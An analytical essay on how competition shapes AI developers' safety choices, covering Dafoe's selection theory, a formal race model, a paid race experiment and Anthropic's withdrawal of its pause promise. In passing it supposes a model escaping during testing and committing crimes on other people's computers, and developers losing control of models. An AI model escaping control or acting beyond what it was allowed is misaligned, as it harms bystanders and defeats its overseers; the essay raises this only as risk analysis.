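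Lock-in and publication call for different precautions. Someone worried about lock-in should support alternatives early and avoid large commitments before results are in. With publication, the order of decisions matters, because a developer can publish a closed model later but can't undo publication. OpenAI relied on this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

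Economists have shown that waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who isn't especially cautious. Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 10, with a 10 per cent chance that it also allows harm worth 80. Publishing now is worth 10 − (0.1 × 80) = 2 on average. Suppose also that six months of testing would reduce the benefits to 8 but show whether the harm is possible. The developer would then publish only if the model is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 on average. The advantage disappears if the tests reveal nothing, or if somebody else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

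A published model also matters less as better ones replace it, at least for ordinary uses. But a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, does not become harmless when a newer model can help more. Defences may improve, though the developer no longer controls whether they improve in time.

Publishing a model's weights can work against lock-in. Researchers outside the large companies can study and change the weights, and test safeguards that the developer has ignored. Customers can run the model themselves and depend less on a single supplier. But free copies of a good conventional model also give people a reason to build on the conventional design, which could make it harder for an alternative like Scientist AI to find users.

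## Competition as selection: when rivals remove the choice

Momentum and lock-in both come from what people have already built, bought or learned. A company free of both can still lose a choice when a rival takes the advantage the company declined. Dafoe based his account of technological change on this kind of competitive pressure, and AI executives often cite it to explain why they can't slow down alone.

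### Through the open door

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition "forces us through" the door that a new technology opens. He was answering an old argument against determinism, that technology "merely opens the door" and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Many groups ignore a new technology at first, but one adopts it and gains an advantage, such as cheaper goods or a stronger army. The others then adopt it too, or gradually lose customers, land or people to that group. This can happen even if nobody wants it. If a hundred villages prefer to live without firearms and one does not, the hundred can do so only until the armed village tries to take their land.

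Dafoe describes several levels of selection, and a choice can survive at one level and fail at another. The form of a new kind of art, for example, depends at first on its inventor's own ideas, but spreading it everywhere requires money and the tolerance of other groups. Dafoe therefore places psychology and culture at the lower levels, with economic and military competition above them. His thesis puts the natural environment at the top, since a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust the resources it lives on. The higher levels often act slowly. During decades without a war, a state's own politics can seem to decide everything.

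Most groups avoid conquest or bankruptcy because they see it coming and adapt. Dafoe compares this to the history of aviation, in which engineers could find a good wing by testing designs in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one aircraft after another. Governments and companies likewise try to work out what competition would do to them, and act before it does.

Anticipation makes the theory harder to test. When a chief executive releases a model early because a rival might release one next month, the records will show only what the executive believed about the rival. Dafoe concedes that a critic could equally attribute such behavior to the ideology of capitalism or of military greatness. The belief may also be wrong, and a company that always matches its rivals never learns whether it had to, unlike engineers, who eventually fly their aircraft and find out whether the wind tunnel misled them.

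Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and doesn't plan its cities around the risk of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks warnings about national security still influence governments. The objection applies less to AI developers, whose rivals can take customers within weeks.

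### Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe wanted a historical case in which a society had openly refused a useful technology. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868.

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543. According to Japan's transport and tourism ministry (MLIT), the lord of the island of Tanegashima bought two muskets and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. Armies used guns heavily in the civil wars that brought the Tokugawa to power. The new government then restricted travel, foreign trade, and the making and owning of weapons. In Dafoe's account, it gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had forgotten how to make them.

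In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind and cannon that could bombard the shore. Dafoe says that Perry gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and told them he would return in a year. When they asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, whose leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war.

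Historians dispute the part about the guns. Dafoe's version resembles *Giving Up the Gun*, a 1979 book in which Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese stopped using guns for more than two centuries after 1637. Enomoto, writing about Japanese gun control, notes that most English-language accounts rely on Perrin, and that Japanese historians reject his argument as contrary to the archives. Peasants as well as warriors kept guns. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) describes villagers who used them mainly as farm tools, to drive animals away from crops. Gunsmiths also kept their skills, and in the early nineteenth century one of them, Kunitomo Ikkansai, was building air guns and telescopes.

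Japan therefore restricted guns and largely stopped improving them, but it did not give them up. The Tokugawa had beaten their rivals at home, and peace removed most of the reason to develop better weapons. Rulers who have just won a civil war also have an obvious interest in keeping weapons away from everyone else, so this looks more like a winner keeping an advantage to itself than a society refusing one. The case still fits Dafoe's theory, because the pressure to improve weapons faded when the competition did.

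Muskets would not have stopped Perry anyway. Japan lacked steam engines, modern artillery and the industry to make them, and it would have been about as exposed if it had kept all its muskets but stayed out of world trade. The case is good evidence that a society can't fall far behind its rivals indefinitely. It is much weaker evidence about a society that keeps up in general but declines a single dangerous technology, which is closer to what an AI developer does when it holds back a model.

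Wiblin pointed out that Japan could fall so far behind only because it was an island. He suggested that on the Asian steppe, fear of invasion would have forced it to keep up. He is probably right, but the sea alone was not enough to protect Japan. Armies could cross it, as Japan had shown by landing more than 100,000 soldiers in Korea in 1592. Japan was also safe because no neighbour strong enough to invade was trying to. Steamships later weakened the barrier without any change in Japan itself.

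Some Japanese officials saw the danger before 1853. After Britain defeated China in the Opium War, the shogunate relaxed its order to fire on foreign ships. The domain of Saga, which helped guard the port of Nagasaki, was casting iron cannon before Perry arrived. This supports Dafoe's point about anticipation, but it also shows how uneven anticipation can be, since only a few domains prepared.

Even on the sceptics' reading, the shogunate kept Japan out of military competition for about two hundred years. Generations of Japanese lived their whole lives in that period, so it mattered even if, as a determinist can argue, it was only a delay.

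### What happens when the rivals are gone

Unlike momentum and lock-in, selection depends on the presence of rivals. A monopoly electricity company would still have loans to repay, trained staff and customers whose motors run at one frequency. A national railway with no competitors is still stuck with its gauge. In Japan, by contrast, the pressure to improve weapons faded once the Tokugawa had no one left to fight.

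The remedies differ too. A government can pay to convert equipment, as Britain did for its grid, or subsidise a neglected design. Money helps much less against selection, unless an actor has enough to survive falling behind its rivals. An actor with less money can keep to a limit only if its rivals accept the same one. An AI executive who says "we had no choice" could be describing any of these pressures. If all of Anthropic's competitors closed, it would still owe its suppliers for computing, but it could take longer to test its models.

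### The race model

Dafoe's theory explains why groups copy their rivals, but not how much caution they give up by copying them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) calculates this for an imaginary race to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team can gain by reducing safety.

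A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each race it wins instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

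s = µ / (e × n)

or, if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

When µ = 1.5 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. Five teams each choose 1.5/5 = 0.3, and the chance rises to 70 per cent. A team's own carelessness harms it only when it wins. With five teams, each team wins only one race in five, but lowering its safety level raises its chance of winning by as much as it does with two teams.

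Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.6 chooses 0.3, and only a team with the maximum, 1.5, still chooses 0.75. A team that knows it is weak has less reason to be cautious than one that knows neither team's capability, which has to consider that it may already be ahead and that reducing safety would then add danger without any gain. The stronger team still wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5.

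If every team knows every team's capability, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. Suppose enmity is 1, meaning that a team gains nothing from a rival's success, and the leader is ahead by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, which would give it almost a 20 per cent chance of success. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.4, where the second team could win only by taking no precautions at all. At this level of enmity, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, so close races are the most dangerous.

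| Chance of disaster (µ = 1.5, e = 1) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 25% | 70% |
| Each team knows only its own | 50% | 75% |
| All teams know all capabilities | 52% | 75% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk a great deal. If e falls to 0.5 and the teams know no capabilities, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 40 per cent. More teams don't always increase the risk. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

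The result about information concerns only what teams know about each other's *capability*. It seems to be bad news for safety in frontier AI, since developers publish test scores and outside groups rank their models. But Armstrong and colleagues did not model a team that wrongly suspects its rivals of cutting corners and would be more careful if it could see that they weren't, so their model doesn't support keeping safety tests secret.

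In the model, there is also only one prize, teams make no agreements, and precautions always slow a team down. Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model is useful for showing that teams can knowingly accept a high chance of disaster, even though they consider it the worst outcome, because each team bears only part of the harm its carelessness causes.

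### People playing the race for money

A model can't show whether people behave this way. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment with paid volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test on the rules. About 44 per cent of the people in the main analysis were South African and 11 per cent Polish, and their average age was 28.

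The researchers paired the participants and told them to imagine running rival technology companies. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

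Choosing Unsafe put only the winner, or tied players, at risk. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything earned in the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk.

These rules reward a little cheating. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, nine from the rounds and 50 from the prize. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent group, that player's risk is only 10 per cent, and their expected earnings are about 99 units.

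From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and about 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict their behaviour. The data supported neither prediction. Part of the reason may be that the maximum risk matters little to a player who needs only one more Unsafe round than the rival.

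The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. In the strongest, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. For a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, that would mean a rise to about 70 per cent. Players who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. But the link with the rival's last move was weaker in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

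The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis also included first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. These patterns don't establish causation, a limitation stated in the paper.

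Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated selection directly, in a population whose members copy strategies that earn more. Some players always chose Safe, and others always chose Unsafe. The rest opened with either Safe or Unsafe and then copied their rival's previous move. Under strong selection, players who always chose Unsafe did best at the lowest risk. Copiers who opened with Unsafe did best at 60 per cent risk, and copiers who opened with Safe did best at 90 per cent. The real participants were much less consistent, and the simulation matched them most closely when selection was much weaker and strategies changed at random more often.

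Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition caused the Unsafe choices. People might have made many of the same choices without a rival, because Unsafe paid more in every round. The risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also harm people with no stake in the race. The players were also strangers playing for £2, with no employees who might resign, no customers or regulators, and no way to contact their rival. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that people react more to what a rival has just done than to the size of the risk they face.

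### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also make companies safer. He described this "race to the top" to the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024. In his account, one company adopts a good practice, which attracts recruits and improves its reputation. Its rivals copy the practice because none wants to look like the irresponsible one. The first company loses its advantage, but the whole industry improves. Amodei's example was interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which he said had drawn people to Anthropic.

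Dafoe's mechanism can also favour careful companies, because selection spreads whatever attracts resources. If customers and staff prefer careful companies, careless ones lose ground. The race model gives an idea of how much this could matter. If these rewards make up half the ground a team loses by being careful, the effect is the same as doubling µ from 1.5 to 3. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', the chance of disaster then falls from 25 per cent to zero with two teams, and from 70 to 40 per cent with five.

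Safety practices have spread between companies, as frontier safety frameworks did from Anthropic to eleven others, but it is harder to show that the rewards Amodei describes were the reason. OpenAI published a study of the features inside GPT-4 in June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic published a similar study of its own model. OpenAI can't have copied such a large project in two weeks, and its researchers had worked on interpretability before Anthropic existed. Both companies may simply have found interpretability useful.

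There is better evidence that a reputation for safety can win a company valuable staff. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic later that month. But OpenAI disbanded the team, and losing Leike did not change its mind. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause despite its own reputation for safety.

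Economists have studied the general question for much longer, and their answer depends on whether accidents harm customers or other people. Trout (2025) reviews this work in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and applies it to frontier AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI and argues that developers should have to buy insurance against catastrophes, so he has an interest in finding that markets neglect such risks. But his argument doesn't depend on that interest, because it rests on the distinction between who is harmed.

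Companies have good reason to prevent accidents that harm their customers. If a model invents court cases, law firms will look for one that doesn't, so a developer that solved the problem would win a lot of business. When products are close substitutes, companies may even spend more on this kind of safety than it is worth to take each other's customers. This incentive works best when buyers can see how safe a product is. Reputation can partly make up for it when they can't, but Trout reports that it works less well as competition increases.

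Suppose, to take one of Trout's examples, that a model escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers. The victims never bought the model, so they can't take their business elsewhere. A developer gains few sales by preventing the escape, and its rivals may be able to use its research for free. The developer also has to pay for the research in advance, and competition leaves it with fewer sales to spread the cost over. A $100 million project costs one cent per sale for a company with ten billion sales, but ten cents for a company with one billion.

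Studies have found that companies with low profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries. In theory the effect can also go the other way, because a company more likely to be ruined by an accident than by poor sales may take extra care. Trout thinks AI start-ups fear falling behind much more than they fear a rare disaster.

The direct evidence for this argument is thin. One study found that industries with fewer competitors spent more on controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it. For AI, Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. When the question gave everyday harms such as bias as examples, about the same share wanted more priority, but fewer answered "much more". Trout takes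 this as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. That is plausible, but the survey measured opinions rather than spending, and companies can rush tests for reasons other than competition.

The two kinds of accident also overlap. A business that lets an AI agent run its computers wants the agent to follow its instructions, and some of the research that makes agents do this should also help prevent larger disasters. As customers give agents more control, they may pay for more of this work. They are much less likely to pay for safeguards against misuse. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack would prefer a model without them, and honest customers mostly notice a safeguard when it blocks a harmless request.

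Companies also have a common interest in avoiding an accident that would discredit them all. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that a failure at one plant could damage the whole industry, so they founded an institute that inspects and grades plants. The industry's insurer requires membership and uses the inspections when it sets premiums. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But it took an accident to prompt it, and federal regulators backed it with the power to revoke a plant's licence. Most of the operators were also regional monopolies, so a company that spent more on safety did not risk losing customers to a cheaper rival.

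## The argument that restraint by one company defeats itself

Some AI developers claim that stopping alone would not only cost them their position but also leave the world in more danger. Anthropic made this claim official policy in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious safeguards take time to build.
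2. Rivals will not build the same safeguards.
3. A developer that takes the time anyway loses its lead.
4. Without a lead, it loses its influence over how safely anyone builds AI.
5. The least careful developer sets the overall level of risk.
6. So no company should bind itself to stop alone.

A developer that accepts the argument can believe that what is good for its business is also good for the public. This gives developers a motive to accept the argument too easily, though it could still be right.

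### How Anthropic made its promise and dropped it

The first version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, grouped its safeguards into a series of AI Safety Levels. If a model became dangerous enough to need the next level's safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would pause development and release until they were. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had left the higher levels largely undefined and had hoped that governments would see the danger by the time models reached those levels, and would help.

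The promise always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Version 2, in October 2024, widened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If a respectable competitor had been a month away from releasing an unfiltered model that could help make biological weapons, Anthropic could have used the 2024 exception but probably not the 2023 one. Anthropic also promised to press the US government to act if it lowered its safeguards in this way.

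The policy had its most important test in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic training make biological weapons, so it launched the model with the third level of safeguards. Eight days earlier, it had changed that level so that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as minor. The company reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may well be right, but because Anthropic changed the requirement so soon before it had to meet it, outsiders can't tell whether the original would have delayed the launch.

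On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which kept only a higher threshold for automated research. If a model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, but it would not automatically have had to pause.

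In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It replaced the promise with a list of measures it planned to take whatever its rivals did, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

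Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, keeps the same reasoning, including the admission that the situation has not arisen. In April the company had added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. The current text goes a little further and states that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Any company is free to pause its own work, so this language indicates Anthropic's intentions but doesn't commit it to anything.

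### Competition or bad design?

Anthropic's staff gave different reasons for dropping the promise. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models, and that he saw little sense in promising to act alone while competitors were racing ahead. A PC Gamer headline more bluntly called pausing "basically pointless when everybody else is blazing ahead".

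Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described it mainly as a repair to a badly designed policy. The higher safety levels seemed to require security that could keep out state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security so quickly without slowing down drastically or pausing, possibly for years. This put pressure on the people who assessed the models to find that they hadn't crossed the threshold, because finding that one had could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky didn't think the assessors had made unreasonable decisions so far, but he had felt the pressure himself. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

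Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so he has an interest in the company. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the promises. Karnofsky's complaint about the assessments is still convincing, and it applies to any rule under which a company tests its own product and faces a heavy penalty for a bad result. The usual remedy is to have someone else run the test. Anthropic mostly removed the penalty instead, although it also promised outside reviews of some of its risk reports.

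In its official announcement, Anthropic added two more reasons. First, the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such trials finished, more powerful models were available. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation, so the government help that Anthropic had hoped for looked unlikely.

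### What safeguards cost, and whether rivals match them

Anthropic's experience up to 2026 doesn't support the idea that a careful company has to fall behind. The company reported that it had introduced the third level of safeguards on its own and "at reasonable costs". It also credited the policy with making it build better filters. How long a safeguard takes to build therefore depends partly on how badly a company needs it, and the threat of having to stop training is a strong incentive to work faster.

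The next level of security would be much more expensive. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which describes the highest of its five security levels as "currently not possible". That level is meant to withstand the most capable states when a theft is one of their top priorities. But Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry mostly call for RAND's fourth level, so the example makes the recommended task look harder than it is. Still, reaching the fourth level would probably slow a company down a lot, because the company would have to protect models from state-level attackers while thousands of employees and computers are using them.

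Rivals have matched some of Anthropic's safeguards. Some have published similar policies and added filters to block help with biological weapons. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, OpenAI turned on stronger biological safeguards for a new agent in ChatGPT. OpenAI might have done so without Anthropic's example, but Anthropic was not the only company bearing the burden of such safeguards.

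Rivals are much less likely to match a pause. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) describes an industry moving the other way, including companies that once broadly prohibited military uses of their models and now seek military work. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. This is probably true of at least one of them, but no leading developer has paused long enough to show how the others would respond.

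Anthropic's actions also affect what its rivals do. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. Anthropic withdrew its promise because others wouldn't match it, and the withdrawal made them less likely to do so.

### Leads and influence

A developer that pauses loses its lead only if the pause is longer than the lead. A company that is four months ahead and pauses for six weeks is still about two and a half months ahead. The argument is therefore strongest against long or open-ended pauses. Anthropic's old promise was open-ended because the company would have had to wait until its safeguards were ready, but its training delay of November 2026 was more limited.

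A developer that falls behind may keep its influence. When Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly better than any model Anthropic had, yet rivals and legislators borrowed from the policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, doesn't build frontier models, but in 2026 Anthropic gave it a private version of a risk report to review, along with a lot of other confidential data.

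Some influence does require being near the front. Researchers need access to the newest models to study problems that only those models have, and they need a lot of computing power. Governments are also more likely to consult a company whose products matter. A developer that stopped for three years would probably lose most of these advantages, while one that dropped from first place to a close third might lose very little. Anthropic doesn't distinguish between these cases in its argument.

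A pause might itself influence others. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted governments to act. But Karnofsky thinks that while the evidence remains ambiguous, most people would see a pause as a false alarm and would be less likely to believe the company next time. The nearest precedent slightly favours Karnofsky. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, many researchers dismissed the decision as publicity. But GPT-2 was a small language model with no demonstrated capacity for serious harm, and a company that gave up billions of dollars in sales would be harder to accuse of seeking attention.

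### Does the least careful developer set the risk?

This premise is most convincing for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the least protected model that is good enough. If five companies filter such requests and a sixth offers an equally capable model without filters, the five companies' filters do little more than inconvenience that person.

The argument is less convincing for accidents. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control of a model and causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 2 per cent, the total falls to about 21 per cent, even if the other two change nothing.

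The same calculation shows when stopping would make things worse. If one of the three original developers stopped entirely, the total risk would fall from 27 to 19 per cent. That benefit would be cancelled out only if the other two became so much more reckless as a result that each one's risk rose from 10 to nearly 15 per cent. If the developer that stopped had a risk of only 2 per cent, a rise from 10 to about 11 per cent for each of the others would cancel out the benefit. The argument against stopping is therefore much stronger for a developer whose own models are already fairly safe.

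Anthropic's old promise required a pause only if the company could not make its models acceptably safe. Its own models would then be a large part of the danger, and stopping would remove a lot of risk directly. The argument that restraint defeats itself is therefore weakest in the cases the promise was meant to cover. Anthropic could reply that its models might be too dangerous by its own standards and still much less dangerous than everyone else's. This may be true, but outsiders would need good evidence of it, and that evidence would have to come from the tests Anthropic found so ambiguous.

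The premises are also in some tension. If rivals won't copy expensive safeguards and the least careful company decides the outcome, it isn't obvious what a careful leader's influence achieves. The best answer is that rivals will copy research and safeguards that are cheap, and governments can force them to adopt the rest. In that case, a leader needs to keep producing cheap safeguards and argue hard for regulation.

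### Every developer can make the same argument

City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes Coxon on the attitude at Anthropic: "They believe no one else will act responsibly". In his account, the staff understood the stakes but concluded that they had to build the technology themselves despite the risk.

Anthropic and several of its competitors began with the thought that AI would be in better hands if they took part. In 2015, OpenAI's founders worried that Google would control advanced AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to the existing companies. Each new company added another competitor to the race. Even companies that publish their models' weights can justify taking part this way. The French developer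 Mistral told Axios that it was a risk for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else.

The developers who make this argument can't all be the most careful, though one of them may be safer than the rest. They could all be right that their rivals would carry on without them, in which case every company continues even if all of them would rather that everyone stopped. The argument gives a developer as much reason to want a rule that stops everyone as it does to avoid stopping alone.

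OpenAI had written a version of the argument into its own policy ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, and added a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

- It must first confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed.
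- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI's clause is usefully narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception because, according to OpenAI's public summary, it depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can see. Anthropic could act on its own belief that a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must also announce any change, which gives critics a chance to object. The other conditions are weaker than they look. Once a dangerous model is on the market, a second one can easily seem to add little risk, and being "more protective" than a company with almost no safeguards is a low standard. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

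Still, a clause like this keeps more of the original promise than version 3.0 did. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until a rival does something specific, and OpenAI then has to explain itself. Anthropic removed its promise before any rival had done such a thing.

### What critics made of the change

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so will be less embarrassing. Under the old policy, the company would have had to publicly break a promise or invoke the exception. Now it can report that the risk is too high and explain why it is going ahead anyway. They expect the public to react less strongly to that.

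In return, Anthropic agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months. These reports also cover unreleased models that it uses internally, if they pose significant extra risks. It also publishes a list of safety goals and reports on whether it has met them. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its independent trust must both approve the report. Williams and Freund value this openness, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. They also think it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

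They compare three options for Anthropic when it could no longer meet its own requirements. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty is better than keeping a promise the company won't follow. This is a good argument against pretending, but it is less persuasive about timing, because Anthropic did not have to choose yet. Anthropic did keep a narrower promise to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest rivals have strong safeguards.

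*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the campaign, said in its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it was joining a coalition. But in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that it had led the statement, and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The share sale raised over $81 billion, so the statement doesn't seem to have deterred many investors.

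Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners, as well as Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, and Nate Soares, who heads an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. They agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved, but they would disagree completely about what it should do instead. The statement also doesn't address Anthropic's claim that stopping while others continued would make matters worse. The word "quietly" is unfair to version 3.0, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation, but it fits the wider exception of 2024, which was in a footnote.

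Twelve days later, Dario Amodei gave the company's side in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI, and that this matters even more when many of them can build it. City AM reported that he and Kaplan had also joined more than 1,000 AI workers in calling for an international effort to develop ways to slow frontier AI. That call is consistent with the argument in Anthropic's policy, since if no company can usefully stop alone, its leaders should be asking governments to slow everyone down.

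### A promise with a widening exception

Anthropic dropped a safety promise and gave competition as a reason, so by the simplest test, competition overrode the promise. But no rival had forced Anthropic to drop it. By the company's own account, the situation it feared had not arisen, and it had met its existing safeguard requirements at a reasonable cost. It acted on a forecast of what competition would do, along with doubts about its tests and about whether the next safeguards were possible.

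The record better fits a promise that was never unconditional. In 2023 the exception was so narrow that people could reasonably treat the promise as firm. After October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards whenever it judged that a less careful rival was about to catch up, which in a close race could be most of the time. Version 3.0 removed less than the headlines suggested, because most of the substantive change had happened sixteen months earlier, when few people noticed.

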